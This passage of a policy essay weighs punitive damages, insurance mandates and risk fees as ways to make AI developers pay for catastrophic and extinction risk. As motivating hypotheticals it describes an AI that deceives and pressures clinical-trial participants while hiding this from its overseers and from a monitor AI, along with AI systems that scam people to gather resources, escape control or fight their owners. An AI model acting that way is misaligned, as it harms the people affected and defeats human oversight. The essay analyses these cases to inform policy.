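But insurers turn down risks for reasons other than danger. The 10,000 firms that shared an AI model had the same expected losses as the 10,000 blasting companies, but only the firms sharing a model were hard to insure. Such a strict rule would also have stopped American nuclear power in 1957. Governments can also create cover for reasons unrelated to safety. In March 2026 Chinese authorities issued guidelines to expand insurance for AI and other favoured technologies so that businesses would adopt them faster. CSIS also notes that insurers are not democratically accountable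 and need not consider the public interest. Their refusal is therefore a poor test of whether an activity is too dangerous to allow. A legislature that believes an activity is too dangerous should prohibit it directly.

A requirement to insure against human extinction could fail to distinguish careful developers from reckless ones. An insurer could sell the policy for almost nothing, because it would never have to pay a claim, and every developer could comply. If regulators made the insurer hold enough capital to cover the loss, no insurer would qualify, and the rule would ban all development, however small the risk.

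## Punitive damages for near misses

An insurer has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, but Weil wants developers to pay for it when one of their systems causes a near miss. A near miss is a limited harm that courts can deal with and that shows a much larger one was possible. The developer would pay compensatory damages for the harm it did and punitive damages, which courts add to punish or deter, for the catastrophe it risked.

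Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate, so courts have to impose punitive damages before one happens.

### A clinical trial that goes wrong

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. When too few people volunteer, the system deceives and pressures people into taking part instead of reporting the problem. It hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The participants fall ill and sue.

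The system is misaligned, meaning that it did not do what its makers and users wanted. People found this out because its goal happened to be limited to finishing one trial. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage, and Weil doubts that the people who deployed this one could have been confident it would fail so mildly.

Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. If that $2 billion is divided equally, each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

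Other failures could count as near misses too. In AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes a system that scams people online to build up resources before its operators shut it down. He also points out that criminal law already punishes some harms that never happened, since an attacker who tries to kill someone and fails gets a longer sentence than one who only meant to beat them up.

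### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

- *S* is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- *N* is the expected harm from the uninsurable catastrophes that the developer risked.
- *CP* is that plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total expected harm for which courts could make the developer pay compensation.
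- *EP* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury.
- *EA* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Elasticity measures how far the risk of catastrophe falls when the developer takes precautions against a smaller harm. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If the same precautions reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10 per cent, the elasticity is 0.2.

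In the clinical trial, *N* is $2 billion, *CP/CT* is 1/100, and the last term is 1 because all the participants suffered the same kind of harm. Suppose instead that the system deceived 50 of them and made the other 50 ill by copying doses wrongly. If the elasticities are 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the copying errors, the average is 0.6. Each deceived participant would receive about $33.3 million in punitive damages and each of the others about $6.7 million, which still adds up to $2 billion.

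*N* is the hardest term to estimate. Weil defines it as the expected harm that a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the system, using what the developer knew or should have known. He suggests that outside evaluators could test particular routes to catastrophe. If tests suggest a 1 per cent chance that a system can build a weapon that would do $1 trillion of harm, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that it would build it if it could, that route adds $10 million to *N*. The sum over all the routes tested is a lower bound on *N*, because evaluators will miss some routes.

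*N* covers only harms too large for anyone to pay, since compensatory damages already give developers a reason to avoid smaller ones. Weil's paper sets the limit on what can be paid at $1 trillion. He told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover only up to around $10 billion, and that courts should start with a low limit and raise it for a company that proves it can insure more. With a lower limit, *N* includes more of the risk.

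### How much the developer expects to pay

Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Whether the formula achieves this depends on *CT*, which he describes in two ways. He defines it as the total expected compensable harm, but then says that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done.

The two figures match if the near miss was certain to happen. If it had only a 10 per cent chance of happening, and the system could have caused no other compensable harm, the expected harm was $1 million, a tenth of the actual harm.

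| | *CT* is the harm actually done | *CT* is the harm expected beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Value of *CT* | $10 million | $1 million |
| Punitive damages per participant | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total punitive damages | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| What the developer expects to pay beforehand | $200 million | $2 billion |

If courts base the award on the harm actually done, the developer expects to pay only a tenth of *N*, because nine times out of ten nobody sues. Basing it on the harm expected beforehand corrects this, but makes the award ten times larger, and each participant then receives 2,000 times what they lost.

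Weil's later remarks fit the second reading. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview from mid-2025, he considers a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe when the most anyone can insure is $1 trillion. He says the chance of a near miss must then be 1 per cent. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a developer with a 1 per cent chance of paying must pay $1 trillion. This calculation works only if the award grows as the near miss becomes less likely.

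The second reading is also harder for juries, because they have to estimate how likely the near miss was before it happened. If they put the chance at 1 per cent when it was really 10 per cent, the award will be ten times too large.

### Charging for extinction

Weil also considers a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. Its developer would owe a millionth of the cost of extinction. On AXRP, he puts the value of a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, the lives of 8.2 billion people come to about $82 quadrillion, so the developer would owe about $82 billion, or $10 per person alive.

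Even the richest developers could pay damages for only a very small risk at that rate. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. That would cover an extinction risk of about 1 in 47,000 if a near miss were certain to come first. If the near miss had only a 10 per cent chance, the award would be ten times larger, and the largest risk Anthropic could cover would fall to about 1 in 470,000. A company also cannot turn its whole market value into cash, especially after such a verdict. The $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand when it filed to go public would cover a risk of about 1 in 630,000, again if a near miss were certain.

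Above the limit, the developer is judgment-proof again. The hypothetical training run with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone would lead to an award of $8.2 trillion. Halving the risk would cut the award to $4.1 trillion, but either sum would take everything a company like Anthropic has, so the developer would gain nothing from the improvement. The developer would still have a strong reason to cancel the run or to get the risk below 1 in 47,000. Weil accepts that damages cannot deal with a 5 per cent chance of extinction even indirectly, and would let a regulator ask a court to stop such a system.

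Courts would also need a new way to value the deaths. Weil notes that under wrongful death law, ordinary damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, because nobody would survive to suffer a loss. He thinks a court that accepted the rest of his argument would be unlikely to go that far, but he would like legislatures to make injurers pay for what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Even then, the $82 quadrillion figure covers only people alive today, although Weil says developers should also feel the loss of "all future civilization".

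### Why American courts would resist

A plaintiff first has to show that the developer is liable. In a negligence case, Weil expects courts to avoid asking whether anyone should have deployed the system, just as they ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk. This is one reason he favours strict liability for advanced AI.

Punitive damages also require malice or recklessness. Weil compares recklessness to gross negligence, conduct so careless that even "a normal unreasonable person" would avoid it. A developer that follows the industry's best practices will rarely be that careless, even if those practices are inadequate.

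The requirement makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence. Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which injurers escape liability. If only one victim in ten sues, for example, that victim should receive damages of ten times the harm. Courts have not adopted this approach, and Weil does not expect them to adopt his proposal either. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* adds that courts cannot drop the requirement for AI alone, so they would have to change the rule for every kind of accident.

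The US Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned $145 million in punitive damages in a case with $1 million in compensatory damages. The Court said that few awards would be constitutional if the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was well above single digits. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1. At nine to one, the 100 participants would receive $90 million between them, which is 4.5 per cent of the $2 billion that Weil wants the developer to pay. Weil replies that some precedents allow high ratios.

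The most awkward precedent is *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007, on Justia). Jesse Williams smoked Marlboro cigarettes and died of lung cancer. His family's lawyer asked an Oregon jury to think of all the other people like Williams in the state. The jury found that Philip Morris had deceived Williams about the danger, and awarded his estate $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming "strangers to the litigation". When courts compare an award with harm that might have happened, they may count only the potential harm to the plaintiff.

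Almost none of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt are parties to the clinical-trial lawsuit. Extinction would kill the participants too, but if a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of death is an expected loss of $10 for each of them.

The ruling still lets a jury treat conduct as more reprehensible because it endangered many people, and set a higher award for that reason. Justice Stevens wrote in his dissent (reproduced by FindLaw) that he could not see the difference between doing this and punishing the defendant directly for harm to others. *Philip Morris USA v. Williams: A Confusing Distinction* makes a similar criticism. The difference matters a great deal for Weil's proposal, because the formula requires the jury to charge the developer for the whole risk. A jury with only a vague sense that the developer behaved worse will not arrive at $2 billion.

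A lawyer could argue that the majority's reasons apply less well to extinction. Philip Morris had pointed out that other smokers could bring their own lawsuits, but victims of extinction could not. The Court also worried that a company cannot defend itself against claims by people who are absent from the trial, but an AI developer could call its own experts to dispute the size of *N*. It is harder to answer the Court's remaining worry, that jurors would have to guess how many other victims there were and how badly the defendant had hurt them, because in a near miss they would be guessing about victims who do not exist.

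Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the proposal. A state could pass a statute removing the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Companies could also learn from the statute what they might owe, which he thinks could meet much of the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. Such notice would not settle whether a jury may award punitive damages for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

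### Too few near misses

The proposal depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable amount. If that amount is $1 trillion, the limit is $1 quadrillion, about an eightieth of the harm of extinction. He concedes that with only ten near misses per catastrophe, developers would have too little reason to prevent the most extreme catastrophes.

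Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, suggested that the most capable systems might give no warning, because they would either work well or cause serious harm and get away with it. Weil answered that some systems might try to escape human control and fail, and that others might have goals too short-term to be worth hiding. He did not claim to know how common such cases would be. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that the mechanism would fail for catastrophes that are unlikely to give a warning.

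His stronger reply is that the rule can work without a near miss ever happening. Developers who expect near misses to be likely and very expensive will take precautions, and may never have to pay. This favours legislation, because courts can announce a rule only by deciding a case, and the most dangerous systems might arrive before the first case ends.

Developers might also take many precautions without facing the full cost of the risk. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, recalled that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons added a single-digit percentage to the computing cost and made dangerous answers at least ten times rarer. A developer that expected to pay for only a small part of the risk might still take a precaution that cheap, but it would be much less likely to wait a year for better safety methods while its competitors went ahead.

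### Developers who prevent only the small harms

A developer could avoid punitive damages by preventing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil describes a company whose tests suggest that a new model is misaligned. The company's cheapest response is to train away the particular failure found in testing, which almost certainly leaves the underlying problem in place. The most expensive is to wait until researchers have better tools.

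How much the cheap response saves the developer depends on how *CT* is read. Suppose the response cuts the chance of the clinical-trial disaster from 10 per cent to 5 per cent and leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. If courts use the harm actually done, the developer's expected punitive damages fall from $200 million to $100 million. If they use the harm expected beforehand, the award doubles to $40 billion, so the developer saves nothing as long as it can pay that much. A developer that eliminated near misses would avoid all of these punitive damages on either reading.

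Weil calls this a real danger and relies on elasticity to limit it. He replied to a reader that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the best precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the uninsurable risk.

The published formula doesn't do this. It divides each plaintiff's elasticity by the average, so the elasticities change how the plaintiffs share the money but not the total. If every harm in the clinical trial had an elasticity of 0.2, *EP/EA* would be 1 for every participant and the developer would still owe $2 billion. Multiplying by *EP* alone would reduce the total to $400 million, which matches what Weil told the reader, but the developer would then pay for only a fifth of the risk it took. A court would have to choose between charging for the whole risk and concentrating the charge on harms whose prevention makes catastrophe less likely.

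### Juries and lawyers

Experts disagree by many orders of magnitude about the chance that a given system will cause extinction. If extinction is valued at $82 quadrillion, an estimate of one in a billion leads to an award of $82 million, and an estimate of one in a thousand leads to $82 trillion. A jury would hear experts from both sides and have to choose an estimate.

Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of the danger, even if it is unstated. Regulators have to guess before anything goes wrong, while a jury considers a particular system that has already failed. He concedes that jurors must not let the failure influence them too much, because they have to judge what the developer should have known at the time. This is difficult because the failure is useful evidence that the system was misaligned, but may also make a disaster look more predictable than it was.

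He adds that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are right on average. That holds only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $4 billion or $76 billion, which averages to the correct award of $40 billion. A developer with $50 billion would pay either $4 billion or its full $50 billion, so its expected payment is $27 billion. Constitutional limits on large awards would also lower the expected payment.

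The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a simpler rule that would leave less to the jury. A fixed formula would raise punitive damages for each item that applied from a checklist of ways AI could become extremely dangerous. Weil finds the formula arbitrary because it gives every item equal weight, and some items are matters of degree. He would welcome a formula with terms that are easier to estimate, but says nobody has one yet.

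Trout doubts that courts could estimate the risk well, and also argues that punitive damages would send developers a very indirect and noisy signal about what to fix. Developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. This is plausible given the size of the awards. If a near miss exposed a developer to $20 billion in punitive damages, a legal team that reduced the chance of losing by ten percentage points would be worth $2 billion. The developer would also have a strong reason to hide the incident or settle quietly, which would keep other companies from learning about the danger. Trout would rather charge developers a fee before any harm occurs.

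Weil sees an advantage in leaving developers to work out what to fix, because they know more about their systems than regulators do. He also hopes that the threat of liability would help the more cautious people inside these companies argue that safety protects profits. But Trout's objection is strong against awards that depend on rare accidents and uncertain juries, and Weil's replies mainly show that regulation has similar problems.

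Damages would have little effect on governments. Filan imagined the US Air Force accidentally dropping a nuclear bomb on a farmer's field and harming only the crops, even though five of the bomb's six safeguards were switched off. The farmer might sue over the explosion that nearly happened, but Weil doubts that this would make the military more careful, since taxpayers would pay. The same problem would arise if a government took over the leading AI companies.

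### Bills and verdicts up to late 2026

No legislature or court appears to have adopted the central idea by December 2026. Weil helped draft bills in New York and Rhode Island that would make developers strictly liable when an AI system does something a person would be liable for, if neither the user nor any intermediary intended or could have anticipated it. As he described them in mid-2025, the bills addressed who should be liable but included no charge for unrealized risk. He did not expect either to advance that year. He was still presenting the punitive damages proposal at Harvard in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026).

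*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable, but only once a model has caused catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The clinical trial would meet none of these conditions. The bill would help the victims of a disaster that leaves courts and a solvent developer in place, but it would reduce the risk of extinction only if precautions against smaller disasters also made extinction less likely.

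Juries have awarded punitive damages against technology companies for harm that had already happened. Moody's *Addictive software litigation early signals for casualty risk* reports a verdict against Meta and Google over design features that encourage compulsive use. The plaintiff, who had used YouTube since the age of 6 and Instagram since 9, received $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. This one-to-one ratio is far below what Weil's proposal needs.

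Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* argues that verdicts like this could matter in the pending *Nippon Life* case against OpenAI, partly because OpenAI has published detailed accounts of its models' remaining risks. Such documents might help a plaintiff prove that a developer knew about a danger, which could make recklessness easier to establish, but they would not allow a jury to award damages for a catastrophe that did not happen.

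### Who would receive the money

Weil told AXRP that punitive damages are "really about deterrence", and the clinical trial illustrates this. Each participant loses $100,000 and receives $20.1 million, while the other people the system endangered receive nothing. Weil suggests part of the money could go to an AI safety fund instead of the plaintiffs. The developer would still pay the same amount, so this would not weaken the deterrent much. However, fewer people might sue if the awards were smaller.

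A court could in principle send the money to everyone who faced the risk. The $82 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would give each person $10, much like Nozick's option of paying everyone exposed. But if the system never caused a near miss, the developer would owe nothing, even though it had put everyone in the same danger.

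## Charging for the risk before any harm occurs

Developers could instead pay for the danger when they create it, whether or not a near miss follows. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, and the carbon tax is the best-known example. Faivre and Cen argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that taxes on AI could discourage harmful activity, spread costs and gains more evenly, and fund regulators. Taxes may also be easier to pass than other AI laws, because Congress can approve major budget measures by a simple majority.

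Trout and the AI researcher Nate Soares have each described a charge meant to cover the risk of extinction. Developers would pay the government under Trout's scheme and the people they endanger under Soares's.

### Hanson's foom liability

Robin Hanson's blog post *Foom Liability* came before both. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but he observes that it requires a long list of things to go wrong. There should therefore be many more cases in which only some of them do. He would make owners strictly liable for harm in those cases, with damages of

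*D = (M + H) × F^N*

- *H* is the harm the victims suffered.
- *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose, with *M* above 0 and *F* above 1.
- *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. They include self-improvement, intentional deception and fighting the owners for control.

Suppose *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2. If a system does $10 million of harm and one condition applies, its owner owes $22 million. If all eight apply, the owner owes about $2.8 billion.

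The formula contains no estimate of the chance of extinction. Hanson wants a policy that does a lot of good if the risk is high and costs little if it is low. Lawmakers would still have to choose *F*, and they would be unlikely to choose a large one unless they thought the risk was serious.

Owners owe nothing under this rule until somebody gets hurt. But Hanson would also require them to carry insurance, so they would start paying premiums before then. A response on LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, proposes $10 billion to $100 billion of cover for the most ambitious AI companies. Hanson added in 2024 that the victims should receive only part of the money and the rest should go to "a much more diffuse recipient", which brings his proposal closer to paying everyone who faced the risk.

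### Trout's indemnity fee

Under Trout's scheme, any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power must pay a fee for each training run to buy an indemnity, a government promise to cover its liability. A government agency estimates how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts estimate how likely each is in a regular survey. If the fee equals the expected harm, a developer pays $100 million for a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If a new safety method led the experts to halve their estimate of that chance, the developer would save $50 million on every run.

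The government could pay victims as promised after a $1 trillion disaster, but extinction would leave no claims to pay, so the part of the fee charged for extinction risk is simply a tax.

The fee encourages developers to take care only if taking more care lowers it. Trout criticises the indemnity fees that American regulators once charged nuclear plants, which were a plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed number. An operator could lower its fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely. Yet Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and suggests asking experts about the danger of "an AI trained on compute x". A developer could then lower its fee by training a smaller model, but not by testing a large one more thoroughly.

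On AXRP, Weil raised the same problem with AI taxes. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He would rather tax misalignment than AI in general. Trout does mention setting a separate fee for each developer, which would solve the problem if the experts knew enough to tell careful developers from careless ones.

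### Paying experts for honest answers

The people who know most about a developer's systems work for the developer, and the developer saves money if they understate the danger. The government also cannot wait to see whether extinction happens and then pay those who predicted correctly. To address both problems, Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2004.

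Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

*score = log (share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)*

The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose the question is whether a planned training run is "dangerous", meaning that it has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. So experts who believe the run is dangerous might expect 40 per cent of the panel to agree with them, while those who believe it is safe expect only 20 per cent to call it dangerous. If each side knows what the other expects, and everyone else answers honestly, an expert can expect these scores:

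| What the expert believes | Score for answering "dangerous" | Score for answering "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| The run is dangerous | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| The run is safe | −0.14 | 0.06 |

Both kinds of expert do better by telling the truth. An expert who believes the run is dangerous expects 40 per cent of the panel to say so, but expects the average prediction to be only about 26 per cent, because those who believe it is safe predict a lower figure. That expert therefore expects "dangerous" to be more common than predicted. If 30 of 100 experts give that answer, it scores 0.20 even though most of the panel disagreed, and "safe" scores −0.05.

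Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method on 133 people by asking which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. Weaver and Prelec told some participants that the top-scoring third of them would receive $25 each. These participants claimed to know fewer of the invented items than the control group did, even when they could also earn 10 cents for every item they said they recognised.

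That is encouraging, but lying about all 24 invented items would have earned only $2.40, while a developer might save millions. If the government averaged the estimates of 100 experts, a developer facing a $100 million fee could save about $1 million by answering zero. Trout would either make the reward for honesty much larger than such savings or leave out a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

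Even though its own answer is left out, a developer could still gain if its competitors lied for it. If four competitors answered zero, the developer would save about $4 million. But each competitor would give up its own reward to cut another company's costs, so each would have a reason to back out. Trout would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and stop participants from running their own surveys of experts just before the official one.

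Independent experts, who would make up most of the panel, may have reasons to lie too. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that methods like this assume respondents do not care how their answers are used. A researcher who wants AI development to stop would want a high fee, and one who wants new medicines quickly would want a low one. Trout says the independent experts should have no conflicts of interest, but it would be hard to find people who understand the risk and do not care how it is handled.

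Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that the evidence was still too weak to recommend using them, mainly because respondents cannot see how their answers affect their pay. One simpler method, reciprocal scoring, pays a group according to how close its median answer is to another group's. In a trial with 1,284 people, a version of this method produced more accurate forecasts than asking people for their opinion. None of these methods can correct an honest mistake, so if the whole panel sincerely believes that a dangerous run is safe, the fee will be too low.

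### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would spend part of the revenue on safety research. Every developer benefits from this research, so each would prefer the others to pay for it. Trout's remedy is quadratic financing, in which the government tops up private contributions by more when more contributors support a project. In the usual formula, a project that receives contributions *c₁*, *c₂* and so on ends up with

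*total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²*

If one developer gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. Public money therefore goes to the projects that several developers find useful.

A developer that wanted public money for its own project could split its $4 million among four shell companies and collect the same $12 million. Two developers could also agree to support each other's projects. Trout accepts that the scheme needs defences against both tactics. These defences would matter a great deal in this industry, because the few leading companies that might make such an agreement already know each other.

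### Soares's apocalypse insurance

Soares posted his proposal under the name So8res (2023), in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to halt AI development, and he wanted to show that people who distrust governments can consistently object to what AI companies are doing. Even a libertarian may demand payment if a neighbour's factory covers their home in lead dust. Soares considers it "just theft with extra steps" to gamble with other people's lives when you could not pay for the loss.

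An ordinary insurance policy against extinction would cost a developer almost nothing, so Soares wants developers to pay people before putting their lives at risk, in an amount those people would accept in exchange. Calling this "insurance" is misleading, because the developer is buying permission.

Some libertarians would reject the premise. Murray Rothbard, for example, held that a threat must be immediate and direct before anyone may use force against it, and a small chance of extinction some years from now is neither. Soares does not expect any country to adopt the idea, and told his critics that he was describing a principle rather than a policy. He favours a worldwide shutdown enforced by states.

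### Why it matters who gets the money

If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death is valued at $10 per person, and a one-in-10,000 risk at $1,000. A developer that imposes the one-in-a-million risk on everyone has the same incentive to be careful whether it pays $82 billion to a treasury or $10 to each of the 8.2 billion people alive.

The position of the people in danger depends on who receives the money. If it goes to the US Treasury, a farmer in Malawi faces the risk and receives nothing. Economists sometimes treat this as unimportant because they use the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which approves a policy if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. The philosopher John Broome says in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* that this criterion was discredited 70 years ago. A developer cannot justify putting the farmer at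 risk by pointing to compensation it could have paid but didn't.

A direct payment comes closer to compensation because it goes to the person who bears the risk, in time for them to spend it. But it pays them only for being exposed to the risk, so if the catastrophe happens, the farmer loses everything and has received only $10.

Trout's choice also has some merit, because people might prefer more safety to cash. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it. He also assumes that spending a year's economic output would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of output a year, even if nobody cares about future generations. The figure falls to zero if the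 risk is low and research does little to reduce it. Jones's result is a good reason to spend heavily on safety, but it does not show that the farmer has agreed to accept research instead of money.

### A bill of $100 billion a year

One reader who replied to Soares estimated the total. The reader started with the 0.38 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 given by superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). The reader then valued the world at 20 times its annual output, or about $2,000 trillion, which makes the expected loss $7.6 trillion. Spread over 77 equal yearly payments, this comes to about $100 billion a year for the whole industry.

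The estimate leaves out the value of human life, as the reader acknowledged, so it is far too low. It also leaves out interest and everyone who would have been born later, and it does not include a way to divide the bill among the companies. If each living person's life is valued at $10 million, the same 0.38 per cent would cost about $4 trillion a year, or roughly $490 per person.

### Nobody agrees on the probability

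The charge also depends on whose risk estimate the government uses. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. The table uses the lower figure in the same calculation.

| Chance of extinction | World valued at 20 years' output | Lives valued at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 per cent | $100 billion a year | $4 trillion a year |
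| 5 per cent | $1.3 trillion a year | $53 trillion a year |

Five companies might manage $20 billion a year each, but no industry could pay $53 trillion. The choice of estimate therefore determines whether the charge is an expense companies can bear or effectively a ban, and people who disagree about banning AI would express the same disagreement in their survey answers.

Weil told AXRP that he prefers liability because he doesn't think anyone can yet tell how dangerous a model is before its release. If officials could, he says, they could decide whether to allow it, though a tax might still be useful if they were unsure of its benefits. He expects courts to know more once a system has failed in a particular way. That is a fair objection to a precise fee. But courts can learn more only after a failure, and only if they survive it, whereas even a badly estimated fee applies to a system that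 causes a catastrophe without warning.

### A price that rises without limit

Charging $10 million times the probability also assumes that a person's price rises in proportion to the risk. This assumption is reasonable for small risks but cannot hold for large ones. Broome (1978) points out in *Trying to value a life* that no finite sum compensates someone for certain death, because the dead cannot use money (leaving aside what they might want to give to others). The price must therefore become infinite somewhere between a tiny risk and certain death.

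Suppose a person would refuse any amount of money to face a 20 per cent chance of death. If *p* is the chance of death, one simple formula with the right shape is

*price = $2 million × p ÷ (0.2 − p)*

| Chance of death | At a flat $10 million per life | With a limit of 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | About $1,000 |
| 1 per cent | $100,000 | About $105,000 |
| 10 per cent | $1 million | $2 million |
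| 19 per cent | $1.9 million | $38 million |
| 20 per cent | $2 million | No sum is enough |

The 20 per cent limit is invented, and it would vary from person to person. One of Soares's readers would accept a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if they already had $50 million. The flat rate works well for the risks in most of this discussion, but at the levels of risk some AI researchers consider likely, developers would pay much less than people would demand.

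Broome's own objection applies to small risks too. Economists had tried to avoid infinite prices by asking people what they would accept for a small risk before anyone knew who would die. Broome thinks this takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. If a computer had already put the names of a project's victims in a sealed box, everyone would accept a modest payment for the risk while the box was shut. Once somebody opened it, the people named would refuse any offer. The project kills the same people either way, so Broome argues that the government should not approve it just because people were asked before the box was opened.

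He does not conclude that every project that kills somebody is wrong. If you tried to compensate people in roses, he says, many worthwhile projects would appear to have an infinite cost, but only because roses are a poor measure of large losses. Money is a better measure than roses, but it too fails when the loss is a death.

In Broome's examples the government knows that somebody will die. A training run with a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction will probably kill nobody, so it is not certain to leave anyone uncompensated. But Broome's argument about ignorance fits AI well. He thinks that if it is wrong to exploit ignorance that someone could remove by opening a box, it is also wrong to exploit ignorance that they could remove by further research. A trained system may already be safe or deadly, and its developer may be unable to tell which. If the developer bought everyone's permission for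 $1,000 each and released the system, when another year of testing might have shown that it was deadly, the developer would be exploiting the second kind of ignorance.

### Holdouts and forced sales

Soares's principle requires each person to prefer the money to being free of the risk. With 8.2 billion people to pay, some will not. If one person in a million refuses every offer, 8,200 people refuse. Others might be willing to take $1,000 but demand $1 billion, because they know the run cannot go ahead without their agreement.

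The same thing happens when someone buys up land for a road, but the road can sometimes go around an owner who refuses to sell. An AI developer cannot exclude those who refuse from a risk of extinction, so a single sincere refusal is enough to stop the run, and the developer cannot tell it from a bluff.

A government could force a sale by setting the price itself and letting the developer proceed after paying it. Governments already force people to sell land for roads, usually at its market price, and many people accept this as fair. But landowners can buy other land and can normally vote in the country that took theirs, whereas people abroad have no vote on an American law that puts a price on their lives.

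Soares's argument is also open to the objection that the payment amounts to a forced sale. If someone takes your car without asking and leaves its full value in cash, you might be glad of the money, but they had no right to assume so. A fixed payment also ignores what Nozick calls market compensation, the higher price that people might have bargained for. Paying the victims would leave them better off than a fee paid to the treasury and would deter developers just as well, but developers would still not have the victims' permission.

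### Shares in AI wealth as payment

Developers might say they will pay in another form, since advanced AI could make everyone richer. Soares accepts this up to a point, and would let companies pay partly with a share of the value they create and borrow against their future success. One reader thought this made the proposal almost worthless, because a company that planned to keep 10 per cent of the universe could offer to keep 9 per cent and call the difference its payment, without giving up anything it has now or reducing the danger.

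Real proposals to share AI wealth are more concrete. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. They also discuss Sam Altman's American Equity Fund, a proposal to distribute gains from owning AI capital that OpenAI revived in a recent policy paper.

Shares that a company hands over today could count as payment, because their new owners could sell them before the dangerous run. A promise of dividends after the run is weaker, because the survivors would have to make the company keep it when the company might be far more powerful than it is now. The fact that the dead would miss out on the dividends doesn't weaken the promise, since they would have no use for the money.

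The amounts would also be small. If a company worth $1.75 trillion gave a tenth of its stock to everyone alive, each person would get about $21. If a life is valued at $10 million, that would compensate each person for about a two-in-a-million risk of death. A fund for Americans alone would pay more per person, but would give nothing to about 96 per cent of the people in danger. A one-time tax on stock also costs a careful company as much as a reckless one of the same value, so it would not encourage either to be safer.

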